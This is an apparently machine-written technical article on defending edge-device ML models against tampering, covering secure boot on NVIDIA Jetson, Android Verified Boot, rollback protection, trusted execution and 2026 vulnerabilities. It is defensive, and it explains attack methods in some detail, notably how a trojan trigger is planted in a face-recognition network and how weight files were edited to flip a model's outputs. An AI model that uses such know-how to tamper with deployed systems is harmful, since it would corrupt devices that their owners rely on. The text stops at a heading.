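# Defending edge devices against software tampering: secure boot, trusted execution and checks on the model's behaviour

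## What can be tampered with on an edge device, and by whom

An edge device runs a machine-learning model where the data is collected, outside a data centre. Common examples are phones, security cameras, drones and wearable health monitors. Running the model locally gives faster answers, keeps private data on the device and works without a network connection. It also puts the model, and all the software around it, on hardware that the owner cannot watch. An attacker may reach that hardware over a network or steal it.

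Tampering is any change to an edge device's software that the owner did not make or approve. There are two kinds of defence against it. Hardware and operating-system mechanisms check signatures when the device starts, isolate the model in a protected part of the processor, or send the owner signed evidence of what is running. Behavioural checks query the model and compare its answers with the expected ones. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proposed behavioural checks for devices whose models the owner cannot read out directly. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) recommended them as a complement to signed measurements of the software. The kind of defence that catches a given change depends on where in the device the attacker makes it.

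### A roadside camera, layer by layer

One example of an edge device is a camera mounted over a toll road that sorts passing vehicles into cars, vans, buses and lorries. The road operator charges lorries the most. To save bandwidth, the camera sends the operator only a label and a time for each vehicle and deletes the picture. The model that sorts the vehicles is a neural network, which combines the pixels of each frame with a large set of numbers, called weights, to produce a score for every class. The software stack is everything that runs on the camera, from the first instruction after power-on up to the model.

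The boot code runs first and loads the next program. An attacker who replaces the boot code can choose what loads afterwards and falsify anything the camera later reports about itself. The change looks like a restart to staff at the toll office, with perhaps a minute missing from the records.

The boot code starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and every running program. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models securely on phones, gives the usual reason for distrusting the kernel, which is that mobile kernels contain a lot of code and many bugs. An attacker who compromises one can steal weights and user data during inference, while the model processes an input. *FlexServe* is concerned with theft, but control of the kernel generally lets an attacker write to memory as well as read it. The attacker could alter the copy of the model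 in memory and leave the file in storage unchanged. An engineer who later compared the camera's stored file with the original would find no difference.

Drivers are the parts of the operating system that control particular pieces of hardware, here the image sensor and the accelerator chip that does the network's arithmetic. A modified sensor driver could feed the model footage from an earlier evening, so that lorries passing now are not charged. The operator might detect this by noticing that the data from two evenings is identical, or by comparing the counts with those from a detector in the road surface.

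The next target is the inference runtime, the library that reads the model file, allocates memory and sends each operation to the processor or accelerator. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes it as the last stage under software control before the computation enters the hardware. A tampered runtime can load a different model from the one in storage, or run the right model and override its answer for one haulier's vehicles. In both cases the stored model file is again unchanged, so comparing it with the original doesn't reveal the tampering.

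Huang and colleagues list the contents of a model file as the weights, the structure of the network, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and auxiliary resources such as the list of labels. Swapping "car" and "lorry" in that list takes no knowledge of machine learning, but the operator would soon suspect a fault when cars were reported as lorries. Editing weights can be almost as easy. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple ships inside its operating systems. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone (one with Apple's restrictions removed), they overwrote 16 bytes in the 208-byte weight file of a model that chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent one. The edit flipped the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and turned the eighth into a tie.

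The code that the team inspected did not verify the weights before use. The only barrier they observed was the sealed system volume, a read-only area of storage whose seal the device verifies at start-up. The jailbreak let them make it writable with a single command, and a restart brought the original predictions back. The network is very small, and the team called the model directly instead of watching the system feature that relies on it. The experiment is good evidence of what an attacker can do without such a check, but weaker evidence of how easily an attacker would get that far on a stock phone.

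Preprocessing code crops and resizes each frame and scales its pixel values before passing it to the network. An attacker who shifts the crop by the width of a lane, or darkens the image, makes an unmodified model give wrong answers, which the operator would probably attribute to a dirty lens.

Finally, code turns the network's scores into a label and transmits it. This step may depend on a threshold in an ordinary settings file. Agyemang and colleagues found one in a file beside Apple's filter for US-English text messages, which treats a message as promotional only if its score reaches 0.85. Raising such a threshold would change what the device does without changing the model's weights. An attacker on the toll camera could also write "car" directly into the outgoing message. Oesch and colleagues point out that a protected accelerator, even when it computes correctly, cannot prevent tampering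 with the preprocessing before it or with the results afterwards.

An attacker who controls a low layer usually also controls the layers above it, including any checking program that runs there. The operator receives only labels and times, which would reveal only the cruder changes. Some attacks work at the hardware level, by flipping individual bits in memory or by hiding a malicious circuit in the chip before delivery.

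### Hashes, signatures and authentication codes

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called a hash; the widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Agyemang and colleagues used SHA-256 to confirm that they had restored every file they altered. The toll operator could likewise keep the hash of the released model and compare it with the hash of the file on the camera. An attacker can defeat this comparison by replacing both the model and the reference hash if it is stored next to the model, or by controlling the program that computes the hash.

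A digital signature removes the need to store a trusted hash for every release. The operator keeps a private key, and each camera carries the matching public key. To release a model, the operator hashes it, signs the hash with the private key, and sends the model and signature together. The camera hashes the model it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. A thief who reads out the whole camera obtains only the public key, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them. But the thief could still replace the public key, so the camera needs some hardware or code that an attacker cannot rewrite. Engineers call this the root of trust because every other protection depends on it being correct.

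A message authentication code serves a similar purpose to a signature but uses one secret key, shared by sender and receiver. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver does the same and compares the tags. This is much faster than signing, which suits a small processor sending thousands of labels a day. But anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. A thief who extracts the key from a camera can send false counts in that camera's name, or in every camera's name if the operator gave them all the same key.

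All of these establish where data came from or whether it changed, but not whether it is good. If the operator signs a model that already contains hidden malicious behaviour, the camera will accept it. An outdated model with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature indefinitely, so the camera needs a separate rule for refusing old versions.

### Four attacker profiles

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by the access they need. The roadside cases in the table are illustrations.

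| Profile | What the attacker can do | At the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| A1, query access | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design | A haulier tapes patterns to a lorry and reads the toll bill |
| A2, software control | Control an application, operating system or driver outside the protected region | An intruder logs in over the network with a default password |
| A3, device capture | Hold the device, read its storage, use debug connections, measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, attempt limited fault injection (disturbing the chip so that it miscomputes) | A thief unbolts the camera from its pole |
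| A4, laboratory access | Also open the chip's packaging and place probes on the circuit | A well-equipped laboratory works through several stolen cameras |

The profiles cannot be strictly ranked by what each attacker can do. A thief who holds the camera does not necessarily control the processor's protected region, while an intruder can trigger some faults from software without touching the device. People with different access can also work together. For example, the haulier in the first row cannot change any software, but can exploit a change that a network intruder made last month.

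Oesch and colleagues want every security claim to state the attacker's resources as well: the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. They treat supply-chain compromise and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios. The distinction matters because software signed with a stolen key passes every signature check. The older *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) plots the attacker's access against the attacker's aim, which may be to stop the device from working, spy on its users, steal the model or corrupt its answers. For the toll camera, corrupted answers are the main worry.

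Network access deserves particular attention because it can let an attacker reach many devices at once, whereas someone with only physical access has to take them one at a time. Oesch and colleagues describe the 2021 breach of the camera company Verkada, in which hackers reached 150,000 live customer cameras after the company had neglected measures such as unique, complex passwords and proper network controls. The hackers also obtained addresses, audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. The account mentions no altered models, but it shows how many devices can be compromised when their owner manages them through one poorly secured network.

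### Secrecy, integrity, execution and robustness

Oesch and colleagues list five goals a defender may have, which they call independent: keeping the model and its keys secret; preventing unapproved changes to the model, its settings or its updates (integrity); ensuring that the device carries out the whole computation as intended (correct execution); withstanding hostile inputs (robustness) and protecting the training data; and containing a compromise across a fleet and recovering from it.

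If the toll operator encrypts the model file, the weights stay secret, at least while the file is in storage. Encryption alone does not protect the file's integrity, because with some common methods, flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one. An attacker can therefore alter weights without being able to read them. Signing the file without encrypting it makes any change detectable but leaves the weights readable. Even if the operator does both, correct execution is not guaranteed, because an intruder who controls the runtime can ignore the file and run something else.

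Robustness is a separate problem, because a camera whose software and model are unmodified may still label a lorry as a car if the driver hangs a well-chosen pattern on the back. Agyemang and colleagues measured a weakness of this kind in Apple's message filter for Indian English. Inserting invisible zero-width characters between the letters changed the label on 13 of 20 messages. Signatures and protected processors would not have helped, because the attack changed only the input and left the model untouched.

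Tampering in the strict sense concerns integrity and correct execution, but much of the defensive research addresses other threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. Half of the defences address theft of the model, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers. A model described as "protected" may therefore be protected against theft but not against tampering.

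### Why a trojaned model looks normal

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The standard demonstration is *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018). Their main target was VGG-Face, a public 38-layer network that identifies which of 2,622 people a photograph shows. They used only the downloaded model, not its training data.

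The attacker first picks a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and finds a neuron inside the network that responds strongly to pixels in that area. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the colours within the shape to maximise the neuron's value. In one case this raised the chosen neuron's value from 0 to 107, while the value of a randomly selected neuron did not change.

The attacker needs substitute training pictures for the second step. The procedure starts from an average face and changes pixels until the network assigns high confidence to a given person, then repeats this for every person on the list. Most of the pictures look nothing like the people, but they still work as training data.

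Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on pairs of these pictures. The plain version keeps its correct name, and the version with the trigger gets the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The retraining strengthens the link between the chosen neuron and that name, and adjusts other weights so that the model still identifies ordinary pictures correctly. The running times listed for VGG-Face add up to about three and a half days on a laptop, nearly all spent generating the substitute pictures.

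With a logo covering 7% of the picture as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 78.0% to 75.4%, a loss of 2.6 percentage points. The trigger worked on 95.5% of the original test images and on all images from an outside collection. Later papers often give the loss as 2.35%, which is the average over the networks that Liu and colleagues attacked; Le Merrer and Trédan, for instance, report it for VGG-Face. The text of the original paper describes 75.4% as the accuracy of the untouched network, but the fuller tables on the project page of PurduePAML, the Purdue University group behind the attack, show that it is the accuracy of the trojaned network.

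Those tables also show that the attack's results depend heavily on the attacker's choices. A trigger covering only 4% of the picture reduced accuracy by 22.8 points, which an owner would almost certainly notice, while one covering 10% worked on every image with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Suppose the toll camera had started at the same 78% and lost 2.6 points. An operator who hand-labelled 100 fresh frames would face a sampling error of about four points, too large to detect the loss. The operator would need roughly a thousand frames for the drop to reach even two standard errors. Ordinary frames would not reveal the version with no measurable loss, however many the operator labelled.

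Inspecting the weights is no better because, unlike source code, they cannot be read to find out what they are meant to do. Le Merrer and Trédan obtained both versions of VGG-Face and could see that the weights differed, but could not tell from the differences what the altered network would do. Comparing hashes would reveal the substitution immediately, provided the owner can access the file and trusts whatever computes the hash. Querying the model does not require access to the file, but an owner who does not know the trigger has to find some other input on which the two versions disagree.

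### How many deployed models lack protection

In the newest survey, from November 2026, Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system software and found that 368, about a third, expose their weights in plaintext. Their method errs towards inclusion, since 43 of the 281 raw weight files they counted qualified only on samples in which every value was the same. Models inside the sealed system volume, though readable, are hard to alter permanently, but those that Apple delivers as separate downloads sit outside it. Eleven bundles carry a setting that allows retraining on the device. Their weights may change legitimately, so comparing them with a reference hash would raise false alarms. Apple has not responded to the weight-editing result because the team did not submit it.

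For apps from other developers, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the most recent large count, in *SoK*. They gathered some 16,500 models from about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards, and could extract 48.81% of them in plaintext, or 33.83% after removing duplicates. Encrypting a one-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone took 0.05 seconds and decrypting it took 0.02, so computing time does not explain why these models were left unencrypted.

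Older figures are still cited but are now dated. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that used on-device machine learning, of which 602, or 41%, left their models unencrypted. They reported extracting models from 66% of the apps that did use encryption, by reading the decrypted copy from memory. When Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models, they recovered none in full. Some apps blocked the tool, and others would not start the relevant feature without a local bank account or telephone number. The 66% figure may therefore be a poor guide to current apps, although a determined attacker could get around most of these obstacles.

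Both Android surveys measure whether apps keep their models secret. Being able to read a model does not necessarily mean being able to replace it, because Android verifies a signature over the whole package when a user installs an app. That signature does not cover a model that the app downloads later. Neither survey counts how many devices would refuse an altered model. The closest evidence is the experiment by Agyemang and colleagues, which covered two models on one virtual phone.

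Readable weights make tampering easier to prepare. The attack on VGG-Face, for example, began with only a copy of the model. Tampering can also do more damage when devices carry identical copies of a model. All 22 uncompiled model files in the iPadOS release that Agyemang and colleagues examined match their iPhone counterparts byte for byte, so an edit worked out on one device would fit any other device with the same file.

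## Secure boot and verified storage

A signature check on the toll camera is only as reliable as the program that performs it, and that program depends in turn on every layer beneath it, down to the first code that runs after power-on. Secure boot anchors these checks in hardware. The chip holds its first code, and enough information to recognise the owner's public key, in a form that nobody can rewrite. That code checks the signature of the next program before running it, the next program checks its successor, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call the sequence a chain of trust. (A related practice, measured boot, records a hash of each stage for a distant verifier and stops nothing from running.)

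### From the boot ROM to the kernel on an NVIDIA Jetson

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers with a graphics processor, which manufacturers build into robots, drones and smart cameras. If the toll camera contains one from the Orin series, two small processors inside the chip start first, each from its own read-only memory (ROM), according to NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow*. One loads software from storage. The other, a security controller, uses the keys it holds to check and decrypt that software.

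The ROM has to work for every customer, so it cannot contain the camera maker's key. Instead, the maker generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and burns a 64-byte hash of the public key into fuses, which are one-bit memory cells that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* gives the example of a fuse field holding 1, which can become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0. The hash takes less space than the public key, which can be 384 bytes long and sits in ordinary storage beside the boot software. An attacker can put a different key there, but its hash will not match the one in the fuses.

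The boot ROM first loads a configuration table, which lists the size, memory address and hash of each program that comes next. According to NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept*, which was written for the company's automotive products but also covers Orin, the table on a production board must carry a valid signature from the key stored with it, and that key's hash must match the value in the fuses. Once the table has passed this check, its hashes can be trusted, so a single signature covers several programs.

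One of those programs, MB1, sets up the memory and configures the chip's security. NVIDIA signs and encrypts MB1 with its own key. The camera maker can configure MB1 but cannot replace it, so the maker must trust NVIDIA's code and trust NVIDIA to protect that key. MB1 loads another program, MB2, which runs on the main processor and starts UEFI, the firmware interface that most PCs also use to start an operating system.

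The fuses are used to verify software only up to UEFI, which has its own keys. A platform key signs changes to the key exchange keys, which in turn sign changes to two lists. The allowed list, db, contains certificates for the keys that may sign software. The forbidden list, dbx, identifies software that UEFI must reject, by certificate or hash, even if its signature is valid. UEFI checks the operating system's loader, a file of boot settings, the kernel, a hardware description for the kernel, and the initrd, a small temporary file system whose scripts find and open the main one.

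| Stage | What it checks | Reference for the check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and security controller | Configuration table, then MB1 | Key hash in the fuses, hashes in the table, NVIDIA's key | The chip resets and tries another stored copy of the boot software |
| MB1 and MB2 | The remaining firmware, up to UEFI | The maker's key and minimum version numbers | The boot stops, or moves to another copy |
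| UEFI | Loader, boot settings, kernel, hardware description, initrd | The db and dbx lists | Orin tries a kernel held in a separate partition |

On the newer Thor series, UEFI tries three times to start the kernel from the main file system, then switches to a recovery partition, a section of storage that the system manages as if it were a separate disk. The backup copies also need valid signatures. Damaging the main copy can therefore force the camera onto its backup or stop it from starting, but does not let an attacker run unsigned code.

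UEFI stores its lists in rewritable storage so that the maker can change signing keys without changing the chip. Because the lists can be rewritten, they need their own protection. On Jetson, a program in the processor's isolated region uses a secret 128-bit key to compute a check value over UEFI's stored settings, and UEFI aborts the boot if the value is wrong. The check value is a message authentication code, as described earlier, with the device as both sender and receiver.

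The maker has to switch all of this on. UEFI's checks can work without the fuses, but then nothing checks UEFI itself, and a thief who rewrites it removes every later check. NVIDIA strongly recommends enabling both the fuses and UEFI's checks. If a developer enables UEFI's checks from a running Linux system, an administrator with the right signed file can turn them off from Linux, and someone with access to the firmware menu can turn them off there. If the maker enables them while first writing the software to the device, as NVIDIA recommends for products, only rewriting that software turns them off.

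A maker also has to plan for a stolen signing key. Orin has fuse space for the hashes of three public keys, and the chip accepts boot software signed with any of the matching private keys. If a thief copies the first private key, the maker signs the next release with another one and includes an instruction that permanently revokes the first. This works only if the maker burned all three hashes at the factory. Thor's fuses hold a single hash computed over the hashes of 16 keys, so it allows 16 keys in the space of one hash. On both series the last key cannot be revoked, so that a device always has a key it can boot with. A thief who obtained that key could sign boot software for those devices for as long as they last, which is a good reason to keep it offline and apart from the others.

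Secure boot adds work mostly at the factory and in the release process. Burning fuses is irreversible, and NVIDIA warns that burning them in the wrong order can leave a device inoperable. Someone with access to a well-guarded key must sign every release. The device takes somewhat longer to start but runs no slower afterwards.

The maker can burn in another key to encrypt the boot software. NVIDIA permits this key only with a signing key. This restriction is sensible because encryption alone does not protect integrity.

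### The hash tree in Android Verified Boot

Jetson's firmware loads each boot file whole and checks it before use. Doing the same for a system partition of several gigabytes would delay every start, and the partition would not fit in memory. Android, which runs on some cameras and other embedded devices as well as phones, checks small and large partitions differently. Android's *Use Verified Boot* explains that the device loads small partitions, such as the one containing the kernel, into memory and hashes them in full. For large partitions, it uses a hash tree to check each piece of data when a program first needs it.

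To build the tree, the maker divides the partition into blocks and hashes each one. The maker then packs those hashes into new blocks and hashes those blocks, repeating until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash, which depends on every bit in the partition.

For a 4 GiB partition with 4 KiB blocks and 32-byte hashes, one block can hold 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes, so each level of the hash tree has one block for every 128 in the level below.

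| Level | Number of blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,048,576 | 4 GiB |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 8,192 | 32 MiB |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 64 | 256 KiB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KiB |

The top block holds 64 hashes, so it is half full. The tree takes up 8,257 blocks, a little over 32 MiB, which adds about 0.8% to the partition. The proportion is nearly the same at any partition size. Android's technical guide to Verified Boot gives an example in which its tool calculates the largest image that fits into a 10 MiB partition. The image is 86,016 bytes smaller with a tree than with a single hash, a difference of exactly 21 blocks (20 blocks of hashes and the top block).

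When the camera reads a data block, a part of the kernel called dm-verity hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the tree. It then checks the block containing that entry against the level above in the same way, and so on up to the root hash. A read with no hash blocks in memory takes four hash computations, covering 16 KiB in total. Later reads need fewer because the kernel keeps the hash blocks it has already verified. A 100 MiB model file fills 25,600 data blocks, but the lowest-level hashes for all of them fit into about 200 blocks, so loading the model takes little more than one hash computation per data block. Makers can reduce the work further with a setting that checks each block only on its first read. This still catches changes made while the device was off, but it can miss a change made to the storage after that read.

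The root hash must be signed, because an attacker could otherwise edit the data and build a matching tree. Android puts the root hashes of large partitions and the plain hashes of small ones into one data structure, VBMeta, which the maker signs. The bootloader checks this signature against a key it already trusts and passes the root hash to the kernel. On a partition with a working hash tree, the 16-byte edit that Agyemang and colleagues made to one of Apple's weight files would change the hash of one data block, or two if it crossed a boundary. The kernel would reject an altered block the next time it read that block from storage.

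Android's response to a failed check depends on when the failure happens. If the kernel partition fails its check at start-up, Android does not load. If a block of the system partition fails while the device is running, the device restarts at once in a mode where any program that tries to read the bad block gets an error. It stays in that mode until it gets an update. A camera whose model lay on the bad block would have to handle that error, for example by reporting a fault instead of sending labels. Android also has a mode that only logs the problem and can pass corrupt data to the program. According to the guide, this mode is only for debugging.

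All these refusals depend on the device being locked. In the unlocked state, which exists for developers, Android can start even after a failed check. The guide requires the device to confirm that someone is physically present before it changes state, to erase the user's data, and to show a warning at every start. A device without a screen has to use a light or something similar. A phone's owner will see the warning, but nobody looks at a status light on a pole above a motorway. A thief holding the camera also meets the physical presence requirement. Erasing the data gives some protection, because it would remove any stored credentials for the toll office, and the operator would see the camera go offline. A maker of unattended devices would do better to disable unlocking.

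Unless the maker specifies a key, Android's build system signs the software with a test key whose private half anyone can download from Android's public source code. A camera shipped that way would pass all its own checks, but it would also accept an operating system that anyone else signed with that key.

### Which model files the checks cover

Neither system looks for models as such. Protection depends on where the maker stores the file.

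| Location of the model | Protection against changes |
|---|---|
| Android system or vendor partition | Hash tree, checked as the device reads the file |
| Inside an Android app | Signature on the app package, checked at installation |
| Downloaded by an app after installation | None, unless the app checks the file itself |
| Main file system of a Jetson | None, unless the maker adds a check |

Even on a Jetson set up exactly as NVIDIA instructs, UEFI verifies files only as far as the kernel, the initrd and their settings. It does not verify the rest of the main file system, which normally contains the inference runtime, the application and the model. An attacker can therefore remove the camera's storage, edit the weights on another computer and put the storage back without changing anything that secure boot checks.

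NVIDIA also offers encryption of the main file system, which makes it much harder for a thief to tamper with the model. Without the key, the thief cannot read the weights or choose what an edit will do to them. But ordinary disk encryption does not detect changes, and someone who breaks into the running camera over the network sees the files already decrypted. To detect changes, a maker can use dm-verity, a standard part of Linux. The maker puts the software and the model in a read-only partition, builds a hash tree over it, and stores the root hash in the initrd. UEFI already verifies the initrd, so the chain of trust extends to the model.

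Read-only storage is inconvenient for anything that changes often, and operators may want to update a model more often than the rest of the system. On Android, the main VBMeta structure can name a partition and the key that may sign it, which lets someone else take responsibility for that partition. A toll operator could give the model its own partition, signed by the team that trains it. The team could then release new models without changing the system software, and the device would still check each block against the team's signature.

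When a model is downloaded to a writable partition, the application has to verify it. The application can check a signature on the file before each load, using a public key built into its own code. An intruder who can alter the application can remove this check, so the application should sit on a verified partition. The application also has to check the file it actually loads, because an intruder can edit a file that was verified only on arrival.

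Settings such as a score threshold raise a similar difficulty, because they may differ between cameras and so cannot share one signed hash. For such data, Android lets a device keep its own expected hash in protected storage. Once a locked device has recorded that hash, it cannot change it. This would suit a calibration done at installation, but not a threshold that the toll office adjusts every month or a model retrained on the device.

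Even with full coverage, these mechanisms check data only as it leaves storage, so they miss what an intruder in the running kernel does afterwards. Secure boot limits how long an intrusion lasts, because a restart reloads the signed software. To survive the restart, the intruder must leave something in storage that the device does not check, or find a signed version of the software with a known flaw.

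### Refusing old versions

Android's documentation describes how an attacker can exploit an old release whose signature is still valid. The attacker first breaks into the running kernel, which gives control only until the next restart. The attacker then installs an older signed version of Android, which passes every signature check, and restarts the device into it. This version contains a flaw that lets the attacker stay permanently and even block updates.

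Rollback protection prevents this by giving each release a number and having the device remember a minimum. On Android, the signed VBMeta structure contains the number, called the rollback index. The minimum sits in storage where the device can detect tampering by the operating system. A device may use several indexes, for partitions that different parties sign, and a locked device starts a release only if

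rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n] for every n.

Android recommends raising the stored minimum only after the new version is known to work. Many devices keep two copies of the system, in slots A and B, and install an update into whichever slot is idle. If the device raised the minimum as soon as it started the new version, and that version then crashed, the device could not return to the old one. In the guide's example, slot A has the indexes 42 and 101 and slot B has 43 and 103. Suppose the stored minimums are 42 and 101. The device tries slot B, marks it as successful, and raises the minimums to 43 and 103 on the following restart. Until that restart, the device can still start the old version, which contains the flaw that the update repairs. Afterwards, it rejects slot A.

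The maker has to increase the index. If nobody sets it, the build system uses 0 for every release, and the comparison always succeeds.

Jetson uses fuses for the same purpose, since a count of burned bits can only go up. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* explains that the Orin series uses four groups of 32 fuses to record the minimum version of one configuration table. This allows 128 increases, enough for one a month for more than ten years. The table lists the minimum versions of all later programs, because there are too few fuses to give each program its own counter. In NVIDIA's demonstration, an engineer installs version 3 of UEFI and then replaces it with version 1. The next start stops with a message that version 3 was expected.

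A maker could overlook two details of the design. First, the device raises the minimum in the fuses only if the maker has burned a separate opt-in fuse, which is unburned by default. Without it, the table can stop someone who restores only an old UEFI, as in the demonstration, but not someone who also restores an old copy of the table, since that copy has a valid signature and lists the old minimums. Second, the scheme gives no version numbers to anything after UEFI, including the kernel and the initrd, so a maker who wants to exclude an old version of either has to put its certificate or hash on UEFI's forbidden list.

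An application can prevent rollback to an older model by checking a version number covered by the model's signature and refusing any version below a stored minimum. If the application keeps that minimum in an ordinary file, an intruder can reset it. A model in its own Android partition can have its own rollback index, which the device already keeps in protected storage.

### Flaws in signed start-up code

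Secure boot relies on approved programs being safe to run. On Jetson, this proved false twice in 2026, both times in the initrd.

NIST, the US standards institute, published the first case in its public database of software flaws on 31 March as CVE-2026-24154. Someone with physical access but no account on the device could insert arguments into the boot command line. According to NVIDIA, an attacker could use this to run code, gain privileges, alter data and disclose information. The flaw affected the Xavier, Orin and Thor series. NVIDIA fixed it in Jetson Linux 35.6.4 and 36.5, which belong to the two older branches.

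A companion flaw, CVE-2026-24153, concerned the encryption of the main file system. A program in the processor's isolated region supplies the disk key during start-up and should stop before anyone can log in. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), the initrd did not disable this program.

Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, published by the security company ONEKEY on 3 September 2026, describes another attack, which exploits NVIDIA's start-up script in the initrd. The script reads the settings for opening the encrypted disk from a file that can sit on an unencrypted partition, where anyone holding the device can edit it. The script ran part of this file as a command. The ONEKEY team confirmed the attack on a device whose disk was already encrypted. They gained full control early in the boot, while the disk key was still available, and recovered the key. Secure boot did not stop the attack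 because the script was validly signed and unmodified.

The affected versions included 35.6.4 and 36.5.0, which had fixed the March flaw, so operators who had installed the spring update were still exposed to the new one. ONEKEY reported it on 20 May, and NVIDIA reproduced it by 17 June. By the time of publication, NVIDIA had released fixed versions for every major branch except 38, which serves the Thor series. The fix stops the script from running text as a command and makes it check that each setting has the expected form.

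Kaiser advised owners who could not update immediately to lock the firmware's settings menu, which the attack needed. The firmware stores the menu's settings in an encrypted block, and if the maker has not chosen a key, the device uses a default one that allows an attacker to replace the block. Locking the menu therefore gives less protection on devices that still have the default key. Against a more capable attacker, Kaiser also advised burning a device key into the fuses.

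Installing the September repair does not stop someone with physical access from putting the flawed initrd back, because the old version still has a valid signature and Jetson's version numbers do not cover it. To prevent this, the maker should sign the new initrd with a new key and put the old key's certificate on the forbidden list. NVIDIA documents how to send such a list to devices in an update.

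Exploiting the flaws in the start-up scripts requires physical access to the device, but exploiting other flaws may not. Secure boot also does not protect against a flaw in a program that it has correctly verified. On 24 November NVIDIA disclosed ten more vulnerabilities in Jetson and related software, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026). The most serious is a memory error in a library for encoding and decoding video, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It could allow an attacker to run code or alter data.

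### Old signed programs that nobody had revoked

UEFI devices often accept software signed by companies that don't own the device. Microsoft signs small programs called shims, which let Linux distributions and diagnostic tools start on PCs that trust only Microsoft's certificates. The firmware checks Microsoft's signature on the shim, and the shim then verifies the next program with its own list of keys.

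ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, published on 14 July 2026, identified eleven old shims that still had valid signatures. All were version 0.9 or earlier, and some of their flaws were about ten years old. Some of the danger came from programs the shims trust, mostly outdated copies of the bootloader GRUB 2. An attacker who used one of these shims could run untrusted code before the operating system started, and so install malware that loads before any security software.

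An attacker could bring a copy of the shim to a machine whose owner had never used these products. Any machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party software would accept it, whatever operating system it ran. ESET estimates that most UEFI machines trust that certificate. The failed assumption was that a program acceptable when Microsoft signed it would stay acceptable.

ESET reported the shims on 16 February, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June by adding their eleven hashes to the forbidden list. Banning the certificate would have been simpler, but it would have blocked every sound program signed under it. However, somebody has to find each file before its hash can be listed. A minimum version number blocks all earlier releases at once, including forgotten ones. Shims released since 2021 carry generation numbers for this reason, but these eleven are older.

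The revocation protects only machines that have received the new list. Office computers get it with their regular updates, but an industrial computer in a roadside cabinet may go for years without an update and would still accept the old shims.

A toll operator using Jetson can largely avoid the problem by putting only its own certificates on the allowed list. Nothing signed by Microsoft will then start, so the operator has fewer old programs to keep track of. NVIDIA says a device needs Microsoft's certificates only if it contains an add-on card whose firmware Microsoft has signed. It tells makers who add these certificates to install the current forbidden list at the same time.

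### Faults and flaws in the root itself

These protections depend on the boot ROM being correct and the chip executing it correctly. Someone with physical access to the device can interfere with that execution. In voltage glitching, the attacker disturbs the chip's power supply for a tiny fraction of a second so that the processor miscalculates or skips an instruction. If this happens during a security check, the chip may continue as though the check had succeeded.

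Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used this attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, an older chip found in Tesla's Autopilot computers and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. The chip contains a hidden bootloader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables with fuses before sale. A well-timed glitch re-enabled it, even though the fuses still held the right values, because the processor no longer acted on them correctly. The team could then run its own code with the highest privileges, and extracted the boot firmware and the decryption keys for later stages. The team also noted that an attacker could keep a device compromised by leaving a small circuit inside it to repeat the glitch at every start.

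A talk at the 39C3 hacker conference in December 2025 demonstrated an attack that exploited a flaw in the same chip's boot ROM code. Unlike an ordinary software bug, the flaw cannot be fixed with an update, because ROM cannot be changed, which is also why it makes a good root of trust.

Both results concern the Tegra X2, and neither shows the same weakness in Orin or Thor. The remedies for the affected chips are new hardware and tighter control of physical access. Chip designers can add sensors that detect a disturbed power supply, and can have the ROM repeat important checks so that a single fault is not enough to bypass them. Owners of existing devices can use enclosures that are hard to open and show signs of tampering, and can retire a camera that has been unaccounted for instead of reinstalling it.

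The damage to other cameras depends on which keys the compromised one contained. If the maker encrypts one update for the whole fleet, every camera must hold the same decryption key. A thief who extracts that key from one camera can read the boot software of all of them, but still cannot sign software that the others will accept.

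## Running the model in a trusted execution environment

Secure boot and verified storage do not stop an intruder who takes over the toll camera's kernel while it is running. The usual defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region whose code and data the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. A model that runs entirely inside a TEE is out of the kernel's reach, but the region is often too small for the whole model, so many designs protect only part of it. Most of these designs are meant to keep the weights secret, which does not necessarily stop an intruder from changing the model's answers.

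### The two worlds of an application processor

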